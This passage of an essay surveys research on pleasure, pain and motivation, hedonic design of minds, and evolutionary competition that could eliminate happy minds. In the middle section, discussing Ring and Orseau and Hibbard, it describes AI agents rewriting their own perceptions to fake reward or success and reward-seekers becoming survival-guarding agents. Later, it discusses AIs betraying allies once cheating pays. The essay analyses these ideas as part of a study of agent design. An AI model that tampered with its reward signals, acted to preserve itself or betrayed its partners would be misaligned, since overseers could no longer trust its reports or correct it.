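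Pain alerts an animal to damage and makes it want to get away, and the animal learns not to come back. Pleasure does much the same for food, warmth and company. This learning follows what psychologists call the law of effect: an animal does something more often if the result was good, and less often if it was bad. With enough practice, the behaviour can become a habit that no longer depends on the result. *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* gives the example of a rodent that has learned to press a lever for food and keeps pressing it when full.

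In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls argues that motivation and emotion have a common source. He thinks genes specify certain rewards as goals, so an animal works to get them and feels an emotion when it does. But wanting something doesn't always go with liking it. Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that he and his colleagues assumed until the late 1980s that the two always went together, and that their experiments on food reward in rats changed their minds. Raising a rat's level of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, makes it run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, though, changing dopamine doesn't reliably change how much animals or people like the reward. A mind could therefore enjoy everything without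 pursuing any of it, so anyone designing a happy mind would have to design its motivation as well as its enjoyment.

### Rats with a lever

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered by accident that rats will work for electrical stimulation of the brain. Olds wrote, in an account reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, that they had planned to study a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. The National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999) describes how he used a hand-held button to give a rat quarter-second bursts of current and noticed that it kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the effect in rats, and *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey* (Bursten and Delgado, 1958) extended it to monkeys.

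The effect depended on where the electrode was. In one early experiment, researchers put 76 electrodes in rats' brains, aiming for a random sample of locations. The rats repeatedly stimulated themselves through 36 of the electrodes, avoided stimulation from 11, and showed no motivation either way with the other 29.

In a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, some rats neglected food to the point of starvation, as popular accounts often describe, but they had only an hour a day in which they could press a lever for either food or current. The lever pressing in these studies shows that the rats wanted more current, but it doesn't prove that they were blissful. After Berridge's work, we can't assume they liked the current as much as they wanted it.

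People may be better at resisting self-stimulation. Gómez-Emilsson (2016) writes in *Wireheading Done Right* that people with electrodes in their pleasure centres feel compelled to stimulate themselves when they are suffering, but can hold off and do other things if they already feel good. He gives no source for this. If he is right, someone who usually feels good would be less vulnerable to wireheading than someone who is miserable.

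### Living without pain

Some people are born unable to feel pain because of certain mutations in a gene called SCN9A, as Pearce notes in *The Biointelligence Explosion*. James Cox and colleagues discovered the link in 2006, after hearing about a boy in Pakistan who performed in the street by walking on burning coals and putting knives through his arms. He died before he was fourteen, after jumping off a roof. The six people they then studied had all injured their lips or tongue by biting them.

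Others who feel very little pain do much better. In 2019, Abdella Habib and colleagues described a Scottish woman, later named as Jo Cameron, who had reached her sixties before doctors realised how little pain she felt. She needed almost no painkillers after a hand operation that is usually very painful, and questionnaires showed no anxiety or depression. However, she sometimes noticed burns only when she smelled them, and her hip had degenerated badly without hurting. Her case is good evidence that someone can be unusually cheerful and unafraid and still work, raise a family and grow old. It's weaker evidence that a whole civilisation could live like this, because the people around her could feel pain and worry on her behalf.

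A warning signal can tell people that they are risking injury without making them want to stop. In *The Gift of Pain*, the surgeon Paul Brand describes trying to replace pain with such signals for patients whom leprosy had left without feeling in their hands. Sensors set off a sound when a patient pressed too hard, but patients who wanted to finish a job ignored it. When his team tried electric shocks, patients switched the equipment off before doing anything that would trigger a shock.

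### Gradients of bliss

David Pearce agrees that a mind needs such signals, but he argues that gradients of bliss could provide them because signals depend on contrast, not suffering. In the essay excerpted by Qualia Computing, he argues that constant self-stimulation is incompatible with intelligence because it is equally rewarding whatever happens. Intelligence needs some states to feel worse than others, but the worst of them could still be better than anything people feel today. A thermometer that runs from 30 to 50 degrees can distinguish as many temperatures as one that runs from 0 to 20. In the abstract of a 2025 talk on HedWeb, Pearce proposed replacing pain with a "more civilized signalling system" that never falls below hedonic zero, the point at which a feeling is neither good nor bad. Presumably a burned hand would still feel good, but so much less good than usual that the person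 would pull it away. Unlike Brand's alarm, the signal would be part of how the person felt.

The argument applies equally to a mind whose feelings range from terrible to merely bad, and Pearce accepts that such a mind could also perform well. So he has given a reason to think that capable minds could be happy, but not that they will be.

The thermometer comparison also assumes there is enough room at the top of the scale. Suppose a mind can tell apart 100 levels of feeling, 50 bad and 50 good. Removing the bad ones would leave it with 50, so it would confuse some situations it used to distinguish. To get back to 100, its designers would have to add levels above the old maximum or divide the good ones more finely. Pearce expects them to raise the maximum, but nobody knows how far that is possible in a brain.

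In real brains, pain may also be linked to other abilities. Pearce describes mice given extra copies of a gene for a receptor called NR2B. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain, and blocking the receptor reduces both learning and pain. He suggests adding a low-pain version of SCN9A to compensate, and warns that the complications would multiply as people changed more genes.

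Evolution poses a further difficulty for Pearce. He thinks genes could have produced lifelong bliss as easily as our present moods, but that natural selection worked against it because discontent, jealousy and anxiety helped our ancestors to reproduce. If only the differences between feelings mattered, selection should not have affected their overall level. Pearce could reply that our ancestors' circumstances no longer apply, or that selection worked against unchanging bliss and graded bliss never arose. But some people are cheerful nearly all the time and function well, so evolution did produce something close to graded bliss.

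### Adding happiness to every moment

Arithmetic shows when raising every feeling by the same amount leaves behaviour unchanged. Suppose a mind has exactly three hours, in which it can either mend a roof or lie in the sun. Each hour gets an invented score for how it feels, and the mind wants the highest total.

| Choice | Each hour | Total | Each hour, with 5 added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
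| Mend the roof | −2, −1, 6 | 3 | 3, 4, 11 | 18 |
| Lie in the sun | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 5, 6, 6 | 17 |

Every option lasts three hours, so the change adds 15 points to every total. Mending the roof is still better by one point, so the mind still does it, and now enjoys even the unpleasant part.

Adding the same amount of happiness to every hour can change what a mind chooses if it decides how long a task lasts. Suppose it can finish a repair in two hours, which feel like −1 and 5, or take six hours, which feel like −1 five times and then 5. The quick repair totals 4 and the slow one 0. If every hour of work feels 5 points better, the quick repair totals 14 and the slow one 30, so the mind has a reason to work slowly.

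The dawdling arises partly because the calculation leaves out the time after the work is finished, when a mind that always feels good will still feel good. If it spends the four hours it saved at a score of 5 each, the quick repair comes to 34 and is again 4 points ahead. The constant changes the best choice only if the mind stops receiving it when the task ends. That could happen if somebody rewards the mind only for working, and it certainly happens if the mind dies.

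*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies idealised agents that maximise reward. It defines death as the point after which an agent perceives nothing and takes no actions, and proves that this is equivalent to receiving zero reward for ever. It also proves that an agent that knows how its environment works, and whose rewards are never negative, will avoid certain immediate death as long as another action offers more reward. If its rewards are always negative, it will choose certain death whenever it can. Subtracting 1 from rewards that range from 0 to 1 therefore makes death the best outcome instead of the worst, unless the designer also subtracts 1 from the zero reward that represents death.

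For a mind that cares about its own total happiness, then, a higher normal mood is a reason to stay alive. It may also be a reason to take fewer risks. Suppose a mission would make the rest of a mind's life better by 1 point an hour but has a 10% chance of killing it. A mind that normally feels 5 should go, because 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is more than 5. A mind that normally feels 20 should stay at home, because 0.9 × 21 = 18.9, which is less than 20. Staying at home makes sense for that mind, but it is a problem if the mission is to deflect an asteroid and every mind reasons the same way.

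### Do good learners have to be dissatisfied?

Even if mending the roof is still the best choice, a mind has to learn that it is. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) used simulations to test whether two familiar sources of unhappiness, getting used to what one has and comparing it with something better, help an agent learn. The agents moved around a grid of 49 squares looking for food, which was worth 1 point. Poison took away a point, and most other squares were worth nothing. They estimated the value of each move by trial and error, and usually chose the move with the highest estimate.

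Some agents learned from these points alone. Others also subtracted the value they had come to expect, or compared each result with a fixed aspiration level. With an aspiration of 0.9, an empty square counts as −0.9 and food as only 0.1. The researchers searched for the best settings for each kind of agent, then counted the real points it collected.

| Task | Points only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
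|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, and the agent can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent lands on a random square after reaching food | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped because it made agents explore. An agent that learns from points alone has no reason to prefer a new empty square to an old one, so it wanders at random until it finds food. With a high aspiration level, the agent finds every empty square disappointing and moves on to one it hasn't tried. Expectation was most useful when the food moved, because finding an empty square where there used to be food was a bigger shock.

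An aspiration level of −0.1 instead adds 0.1 to every reward, so even an empty square feels slightly good. Dubey and colleagues say such an agent would most likely never find the food. This seems to count against Pearce's proposal, which is roughly to add a little happiness to every moment.

The agent fails because its feelings have gone up but its expectations haven't. It still expects nothing from squares it has never visited, so the square it is on looks better than any it hasn't tried. In these simulations the agent counts each future step for 1% less than the one before, so an extra 0.1 at every step is worth 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10 in total. Suppose its estimate for every untried move also started 10 points higher. Because the increase is constant, the agent would then make exactly the same choices as an ordinary agent and feel 0.1 better at every step. A permanently happy mind would therefore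 need to believe that what it hasn't tried might make it even happier. However, Dubey and colleagues tested optimistic starting estimates as an alternative to comparison, and concluded that comparison is more than optimism of this kind.

Dissatisfaction also had drawbacks. On a larger grid, where food was harder to find, agents that only compared could become so pessimistic that they took long detours around the food. In a different task, where agents chose between ten nearly equally good options, comparison made them less happy and earned them nothing extra. When the options kept changing, the best strategy was to raise the aspiration level continually. This earned about 7% more than learning from points alone, but the agent grew less and less satisfied.

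An agent may not need dissatisfaction to explore. When the ten options were more varied and did not change, a standard algorithm that favours options whose value is still uncertain earned 4,876 points, against 4,796 for the best agent that used comparison and 4,384 for one that used points alone. It did worse than the comparing agents after a sudden change, but it was not designed to handle change. This suggests that curiosity could prompt some of the exploration that disappointment prompts in us.

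Dubey and colleagues treat an agent's happiness as the reward it learns from, and they admit that this leaves out much, including the difference between wanting and liking. A score of −0.9 in a program need not correspond to anything unpleasant. The simulations are about what a learning signal has to do, and don't show that an animal or a machine has to suffer for it to work.

### The delusion box

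A mind clever enough to learn about the world may also learn to tamper with its own signals. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite whatever it perceives before it perceives it. They considered four idealised agents, which no real computer could run, and asked which would use the box:

- A reward-seeking agent would, because it could give itself the maximum reward at every step.
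- A goal-seeking agent would too, if its designers had defined the goal by what it perceives, because it could fake the evidence of success.
- An agent that wants to predict correctly would use the box to make its perceptions boringly predictable.
- An agent that wants knowledge would not keep using it, because it can't learn anything new from signals it wrote itself.

The reward-seeker doesn't have to be sure the box exists to use it. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and it expects an average of 0.5 without the box, Ring and Orseau calculate that it will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds confident. At an average of 0.9, the figure is 91%.

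Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by letting the environment alter their code. Once the reward-seeker has the box, it can get full reward for as long as its code stays the same. In a simplified case, where the only alternative to its present code is a useless program that always gets zero, they argue that the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The reward-seeker can still see what is happening around it, because the box changes its reward without hiding other information. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to blind themselves to use the box, so they might miss a threat.

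So an agent that started out wanting only reward could end up guarding itself as carefully as one that valued only survival, and an outside observer couldn't tell that survival wasn't its end-goal. Ring and Orseau also found a weakness in the agent that only wants to survive. If trying a new action once made it briefly lose its code, it might never try that action again, even after the action had become safe. They thought a knowledge-seeker might be the best design for general AI. It has to stay alive to learn, but it doesn't become a mere survival agent, because it learns nothing just by existing.

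In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed avoiding the delusion box by having an agent judge outcomes by its model of the world instead of by what it perceives. Such an agent, like Omohundro's chess robot when its goal is to win real games, gains nothing by faking the score. This requires an accurate model, but his page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that any agent with a bad model is in trouble anyway, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

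Hibbard's solution protects goals about the outside world. It would not stop an agent whose end-goal was its own pleasure from using the box, because the pleasure would be real even if everything else the agent perceived was false.

### A cycle of pleasures

Gómez-Emilsson has tried to design a form of wireheading that leaves people able to work and learn. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria comes from exercise or excitement, slow euphoria from relaxing or hugging someone, and spiritual euphoria from a new sense of the big picture. Drugs don't provide fast or slow euphoria for long, because the brain gets used to them and people feel worse without them. Psychedelics, which some people take for spiritual euphoria, don't seem to cause craving or withdrawal, but they are unreliable and can backfire badly. The brain may not get used to stimulation from electrodes, but people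 who use them can become absorbed in one rewarding activity and lose interest in everything else.

His remedy is to have each euphoria wear off while making a different one easier to feel. Two imaginary people, Leona and Link, work hard and enthusiastically in the morning, are creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and relax deeply at night. Rest makes it easier to feel enthusiastic the next morning. They always feel wonderful but never want to stay in the same state for long.

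This does address the rat with the lever. Like Dubey's comparing agents, Leona and Link have a built-in reason to move on, though they are attracted by the next pleasure rather than disappointed with the present one. However, the cycle depends on their own recent feelings, not on events. If the house caught fire while they were relaxing in the evening, something else would have to make them get up. Gómez-Emilsson lists seven traits that happy minds would need, including an accurate picture of their surroundings and the ability to break out of loops, but he doesn't explain how to combine them with the cycle. Pearce's design handles this better, because the fire itself would make Leona and Link feel worse.

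The same cycle might not suit everyone. Gómez-Emilsson cites research in which about 30% of people tended to feel best when they were energetic and another 30% when they were calm, while the rest showed no connection between energy and mood. He expects a reliable version to take billions of dollars of research, and nobody has tried it. He also wants happy minds to do enough useful work to support themselves, so that minds indifferent to feeling don't displace them.

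### Would happier people be less dangerous?

Pearce argues that happier minds would make civilisation more likely to last. Suppose everyone could find out how to make a contagious disease that killed all its victims. He thinks only permanent global totalitarianism might stop someone from using it, and that even this would probably fail. But "constitutively happy people", he writes, would be unable to imagine such a weapon. So he sees the biology of suffering as a deep source of existential risk.

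Misery is surely one reason people want to destroy things, and reducing it would probably help. But a single person might be enough to cause a disaster. If one person in a billion would release the disease, a world of ten billion contains ten such people, and making nine of them happy enough to change their minds would still leave one. Pearce's argument works only if the change reaches practically everybody, and he expects many people to refuse it for a long time.

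Happiness would not remove every motive for destroying humanity. Pearce thinks that idealists are more likely to do so than misanthropes, for example compassionate negative utilitarians who want to end suffering. Because they act on behalf of others, making them happy might not stop them while anyone else was still in pain. A happy classical utilitarian might also be dangerous, since Pearce points out that turning all accessible matter into utilitronium would end intelligent life. Happy scientists could also still cause harm through laboratory accidents.

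If happy people couldn't imagine a doomsday weapon, they couldn't prepare for one either. Pearce recognises a similar problem with raising everybody's level of oxytocin, a hormone linked to trust. Doing so would leave trusting people open to exploitation by anyone who hadn't had the treatment, and might even make them less friendly to outsiders. Happy people would be safer if they could imagine the weapon in detail but didn't want to use it.

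The evidence that contentment makes people less careful or ambitious is thin. Dubey and colleagues mention research in which people just below the highest level of happiness had higher incomes and more education than the happiest people. But income is a poor measure of whether someone would notice a serious threat, and the research doesn't show that being happier made anyone earn less.

An agent can become complacent without being happy. Martin and colleagues showed that an agent that keeps surviving grows more confident that its environment is safe, even if it isn't, because it never observes its own death. Suppose a civilisation begins by thinking it equally likely that it faces no danger or a 10% chance of extinction every year. If the danger is real, the chance of surviving twenty years is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. After twenty quiet years, the civilisation should put the probability of danger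 at 0.12 ÷ 1.12, or about 11%, unless it has other evidence. A gloomy civilisation that reasoned correctly from the same facts would reach the same figure.

The capacity for pain helps a child learn from a burn, but it is less useful against threats of extinction, because a civilisation can't learn from an event it doesn't survive. It has to rely on forecasts and care about them in advance, which people often fail to do even though they can feel dread. A happy mind could do this if a forecast of disaster made it noticeably less happy, decades before the disaster was due.

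## Would competition eliminate minds that spend resources on happiness?

Happy minds that could foresee and prevent disasters would still have to compete with minds that spent nothing on happiness. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that such competition could gradually eliminate everything we value without any catastrophe. Intelligence would survive and might keep improving, so someone who cared only about its survival would have little reason to object.

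He was replying to what he called the Panglossian view, that we have good reason to expect evolution, whether of genes, ideas or machines, to keep making things better. The name comes from the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks that everything is for the best. The view is based on the past record. Evolution turned simple replicators into animals with consciousness, language and reason, and in the past few centuries technology has given people longer lives and much more knowledge.

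But we may have been lucky. Suppose life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, before intelligence evolved. All intelligent observers would live on the remaining planets and look back on an unbroken history of success, as we do. We would find the same record whether progress was nearly inevitable or extremely rare. Even if it was inevitable until now, the conditions that favoured it could change. Bostrom thought we had no strong reason to expect them to last, though he didn't predict that they would change.

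### Minds that outsource themselves

Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploads, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. Some uploads make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to divide a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds. An upload no longer needs to know arithmetic, because it can pay a company called Arithmetic-Modules Inc. to add up its accounts. Later it hires one module to put its thoughts into words and another to make decisions about its personal life.

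Some uploads prefer to do mental tasks themselves rather than outsource them. They enjoy the work but are less efficient, so uploads that outsource gradually replace them. Eventually there may be no work for anything like a human mind, only for individual modules and very large groups of them.

How bad this would be depends on whether the colonies feel anything. Corporations are complex and often very capable, but people generally assume that a corporation has no feelings beyond those of the people in it. A world full of structures like corporations, but with no people in them, could be enormously rich with nobody there to benefit. Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans as long as the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

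Efficient minds might turn out to be roughly human. If an arithmetic module worked well only with a language module made to fit it, whole minds could do better than collections of modules hired separately. Bostrom accepts that this is possible. But the human design may be best only for neurons, which nobody can copy at will or connect directly to someone else's brain.

In his second scenario, everyone stays conscious but nobody has any fun. People value jokes, love, dancing and philosophy for their own sake. The inclinations behind them were useful to our ancestors, but the most successful workers of the future might spend every hour on dull tasks that improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. A hedonist could consider such a society worth a great deal or less than nothing, depending on how the work feels.

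### Why people can afford to have fun

If people wanted as many descendants as possible, men would donate as much sperm as they could and women would donate their eggs. Few do, because evolution gave us a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which used to be enough to make us reproduce. Bostrom calls this mismatch between our desires and our current conditions an evolutionary disequilibrium. If technology stopped changing for long enough, our descendants would probably evolve a direct wish for offspring or a strong dislike of contraception. Culture could raise birth rates faster than evolution. The Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, have averaged nine children per woman.

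Human biology also slows population growth, since a couple can have only about one child a year and each child takes around fifteen years to mature. This has let economies grow faster than populations, so average incomes have risen. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and each copy would already be an adult. Suppose the economy doubled every year and the number of uploads doubled every week. After ten weeks there would be 1,024 uploads for every original one, but the economy would be only 14% larger, so average income would have fallen by almost 99.9%. A government that promised every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt.

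Disequilibrium does not fully explain why people dance and joke, because our Pleistocene ancestors did so too. These activities may be displays, like a peacock's tail, which takes so many resources to grow that only a fit peacock can grow a good one. A witty person shows off a quick mind in the same way. If display remained useful, future minds might keep writing poetry to impress each other.

Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this. Many displays are for attracting a mate, and an upload that copies itself doesn't need one. Future minds might also have ways to prove their abilities that use fewer resources. A bank already trusts a customer's financial statements more than an expensive watch, and an upload could let an auditor inspect its mind directly. Some displays are also worthless in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for status by publicly destroying great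 wealth at ceremonies, and minds that competed like this would be no substitute for minds that wrote poetry.

### What a 1% handicap does

Eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness and activities worth doing for their own sake, can lose to rivals that are only slightly more efficient. Suppose a eudaemonic population and one that spends everything on growth each start with 10 million agents, and the eudaemonic population multiplies by 1% less than the other in each generation. After *n* generations it is 0.99ⁿ times the size of its rival, so its share of the total is 0.99ⁿ ÷ (1 + 0.99ⁿ). The last column shows how many eudaemonic agents there would be if the world always had room for only 20 million agents.

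| Generations | Eudaemonic share | Eudaemonic agents, out of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 million |
| 100 | 26.8% | 5.4 million |
| 500 | 0.65% | 131,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% | 863 |

At 25 years per generation, humans take 25,000 years to go through 1,000 generations. Uploads that copied themselves once a day would take less than three years. Even if only one agent in a million belonged to the faster-growing kind at the start, that kind would make up half the population after about 1,400 generations.

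Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. In a world with no room to grow, the eudaemonic agents lose their resources and eventually die out. In a growing world, they might survive and even become more numerous, but their share still shrinks. If the faster population doubled every generation, the slower one would multiply by 1.98, and its share would fall as in the table. He considers a shrinking share a disaster too, because the fast growers would use up matter and sunlight that happier minds could have used. He also doubts that a tiny minority could stop a huge majority from taking its property.

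Bostrom offers a counterexample to anyone who feels that the winners deserve to win because they are fitter. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but their victory wouldn't be good. The example also counts against Robin Hanson's preference for descendants that spread widely, although Hanson adds that they should do little harm to our other descendants.

### Taxes, subsidies and a singleton

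One remedy is to prevent fast growers from appearing. Advanced technology could make copying almost perfectly reliable, for example by checking each upload against the original before running it. But agents can also change as they learn, install new abilities or come across new ideas. To prevent every dangerous change, a society might have to ban experiment and personal improvement, which would stop it from developing. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them spread, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. He thinks prevention can help only in particular cases, such as laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

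His second remedy is to change which agents are fit. Laws and customs already affect who can thrive, so he thinks calling this help for the weak would be misleading. He would not try to remove every agent without feelings, since some could be useful. Unfeeling robots that owned property might increase the world's total resources so much that eudaemonic agents ended up with more, despite having a smaller share. A ban on outsourcing would lose its benefits, so he prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds.

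Suppose each outsourcing mind earns 100 a year, each eudaemonic mind earns 99, and each group's growth depends on its members' income. If the two groups are the same size, a tax of 0.5 on every outsourcing mind pays for a subsidy of 0.5 to every eudaemonic mind. Everyone then has 99.5, and both groups grow at the same rate. If outsourcing minds outnumber eudaemonic minds by nine to one, a tax of only 0.1 pays for a subsidy of 0.9, and everyone has 99.9.

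Bostrom gives several reasons why voluntary spending, without taxes, might not be enough to support eudaemonic minds. Powerful rivals might rob eudaemonic agents or lobby for unfair laws, and unclaimed regions of space would go to whoever arrived first. Eudaemonic agents might also lose their values as they changed themselves, though they could guard against this by letting trusted friends reverse any change the agents would not have approved beforehand. And if a million people want there to be happy minds in the distant future, each may reason that one contribution makes almost no difference and spend the money on something else.

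A war between eudaemonic agents and more efficient ones would not necessarily end with the more efficient ones winning everything. Unlike plants competing for light, these agents could form alliances, perhaps using mind-scanning to prove that they would never change sides. Some eudaemonic agents might bargain their way into the winning alliance and be permanently safe. But the war would be wasteful, and a doomsday weapon could kill everyone, so Bostrom would rather reach a stable alliance without fighting.

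Such an alliance would be a singleton, and he argues that nothing smaller could control evolution for long. In the tax example, a country that is half eudaemonic and half outsourcing has an average income of 99.5, while a country of outsourcers has 100. If they start the same size and grow in proportion to their incomes, the mixed country has only about 0.7% of the combined total after 1,000 generations. The mixed country might foresee this and give up its happiness policy early. A singleton would have no outside competitors, so it could keep the policy indefinitely. It could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced.

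An oppressive singleton could also last indefinitely, because no rival could overthrow it and the people under its rule would have nowhere to flee. Bostrom acknowledges this risk and leaves open whether we should promote a singleton now. Gómez-Emilsson wants to delay one for as long as possible, although he hopes that there will eventually be one that cares about conscious experience. A singleton makes it possible to protect happiness but doesn't guarantee it. One that was indifferent to happiness could be worse than competition, in which some happy minds might find powerful allies.

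### Rats that give up art

Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" illustrates a broader argument about competition with rats that arrive on an island full of food, where they have time to make art. They breed until the island can hold no more. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out.

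The rats might all prefer an island with art, but none can bring that about alone. Once every rat has given up art, no sect has an advantage, and the art is still gone. Alexander names this process after Moloch, the god of child sacrifice, who offers power in exchange for what people love most. He sees the same process in businesses that would like to raise wages but can't because their rivals would undercut them. So his argument applies to competitors who care deeply about happiness as well as to those who don't care at all.

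Alexander thinks four things have held the process back so far. Sometimes there are more resources than anyone needs, as when a dead whale sinks to the sea floor and the first animals to find it feast. Bodies have physical limits, so even a cruel slaveowner gets less work out of slaves who never sleep. Businesses have to please customers and attract workers. And people can coordinate through laws and customs. Technology weakens the first three. A coffee plantation has to offer its workers tolerable conditions until somebody invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply. His remedy is a kind of singleton, a superintelligence that shares human values and protects them from competition everywhere.

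In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger thezvi explains why indifference to happiness is enough to cause its loss. An agent that wants one thing and is indifferent to another will take resources from the second whenever it can use them for the first. Happiness would be safe from such an agent only if it used no resources or helped the agent get what it wanted.

According to Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, niceness can win if people are 95% selfish instead of completely selfish. Whether it does depends on what the other 5% achieves. If the only effect is that a population grows 5% more slowly, its share falls from half to 0.6% in 100 generations. To avoid this, slightly unselfish agents would have to get something back from one another, or use their 5% to restrain the agents who give nothing.

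Alexander's own essay contains another reason for hope. Some members of the Quiverfull movement, Christians who aim to have as many children as possible, have calculated that if they started at 2% of the population and averaged eight children per couple, they would make up half of it within three generations. But Quiverfull writers also admit that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate only 1.6 of the eight children stay, too few to replace their parents.

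Conversion could save the eudaemonic population in the 1% example too. If 0.5% of the fast growers became eudaemonic in every generation and nobody went the other way, the two populations would stay exactly equal. But this works only if the fast growers are open to persuasion. The technology that would let an upload pass on its love of poetry unchanged would also let an upload that loved only growth pass on that love unchanged.

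In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Alexander imagines that consciousness could return after competition had destroyed it. Tiny, mindless economic agents might follow such predictable rules that their economy behaved like a new kind of physics. Patterns within it might then start to copy themselves, evolve and eventually think. He thinks the new minds would probably live much as we do. Competition might later destroy consciousness again, or, perhaps after several rounds, a singleton might fix the problem and let the minds go on studying the universe. He admits that this is wild speculation.

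### Pure replicators

In *The Universal Plot*, Gómez-Emilsson (2017) treats the conflict between consciousness and pure replicators as the central problem of ethics. He defines a pure replicator as an intelligence that doesn't care how good or bad anyone's experiences are, including its own, and puts everything into surviving and reproducing. It could be miserable, blissful or unconscious. A human can become rather like one, and he jokes that a colleague who takes stimulants to maximise their income may be doing so.

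He describes selection through the systems an intelligence uses to get things done. Each system has an efficiency (how well it turns inputs into outputs for a given amount of time, space and energy) and may also have a valence (how good or bad it feels). An altruistic intelligence considers both, while a pure replicator considers only efficiency. Suppose one system performs 100 tasks per unit of energy and suffers, and another performs 98 and enjoys itself. The pure replicator chooses the first and gets 2% more done. He concludes that evolution favours pure replicators in the long run unless altruism helps altruists reproduce.

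A society could reward altruism, but a neighbouring society that doesn't reward it might become efficient enough to conquer the first, as in Bostrom's argument for a singleton. Gómez-Emilsson therefore wants to find environments where the reward is built in, so that similar environments without it either cannot exist or soon collapse, but he doesn't identify any.

Gómez-Emilsson's more practical hope is an economy that trades in experience. People already pay a great deal for films, music and other things that make them feel good. Happy minds could make a living by exploring states of consciousness and selling what they learned. Drawing on game theory, he says such a group must do well against other successful strategies and against copies of itself, and must resist strategies designed to exploit it. A population that always cooperates does well against copies of itself but is easily exploited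 by anyone who always cheats. An experience economy also needs customers who care how they feel. He accepts that pure replicators would have no use for what the happy minds sold, so such an economy might keep pure replicators from taking over but could not survive once they had.

### Could competition produce kindness?

Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, challenges the assumption that fierce competition destroys values. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is frequency-dependent selection. When a species becomes very common, others gain more by evolving to counter it, so its advantage shrinks. If the 1% handicap worked like this and disappeared once the eudaemonic share fell to 10%, the share would stay at 10%. But the plankton example shows only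 that competition can preserve variety, and that variety could consist entirely of different kinds of unfeeling machine.

Millidge's main argument is that our ancestors also evolved under harsh competition, and they became capable of love and friendship. He thinks this happened because a group that works together can defeat isolated individuals. Affection helps to keep a group together, and anger at cheats protects it. Societies later turned such feelings into ideals like honour and justice. Many animals have similar drives, and Millidge suggests that competing AIs might develop values we would recognise.

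This is close to the Panglossian view, but Millidge says such values evolve only under certain conditions, and that AIs might not meet all of them.

| Condition | What might be different for AIs |
|---|---|
| Agents are roughly equal in power, so a group can restrain any one of them | One AI might become stronger than all the others combined |
| Agents gain by trading | Two AIs that each want only one thing may have little to trade |
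| Cheating is possible, so agents need values that discourage it | AIs might read each other's minds so well that nobody could cheat |
| Agents remember how others have behaved | AIs would probably have better memories than humans |
| Agents can communicate well | AIs might pass thoughts to one another directly |
| Agents can't work out the best action every time, so they follow general rules | AIs might be able to calculate exactly when cheating pays |

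Better memory and communication would make cooperation easier, but unlimited calculation could remove the values that support it. Suppose two agents each gain 3 whenever they cooperate. An agent that cheats gains 5 once, and after that both gain only 1 at each meeting. If there is always a 90% chance of another meeting, cooperating yields an average total of 30 and cheating yields 14. If the chance is 40%, cooperating yields 5 and cheating about 5.7. When the chance is low enough, a mind that merely calculates will cheat where a real friend would still cooperate.

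One reader of the talk objected that people easily drop habits that stop being useful, as a child who asks for lifts stops asking after growing up. An AI could treat cooperation as such a habit and betray its allies once betrayal became more useful. The reader cares about friendship that people value for its own sake, not friendly behaviour that happens to be useful. Another reader pointed out that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only corporations would be dead. In reply to critics, Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and that AIs might cooperate without including humans or sharing the values we think of as good.

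He also speculates that AIs might merge into "super-minds", much as single cells once joined to form animals. An AI would have no reason to join a super-mind that ignored everything it cared about, so the super-mind's goals would have to reflect those of its members. For example, a reader suggested that an AI with 1% of the bargaining power might get 1% of the weight for its aims in the merged mind. Eudaemonic minds would do best to make such a deal early. In the earlier 1% example, they could ask for half the weight at the start, but only 0.0043% after 1,000 generations.

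### Is happiness efficient?

All these arguments for pessimism assume that happiness puts minds at a competitive disadvantage. If happy minds were as productive as any others, competition would give nobody a reason to replace them. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, considers an economy in which investors own uploads and can adjust the uploads' moods as easily as we might take a drug. The investors would choose whichever mood made the most money.

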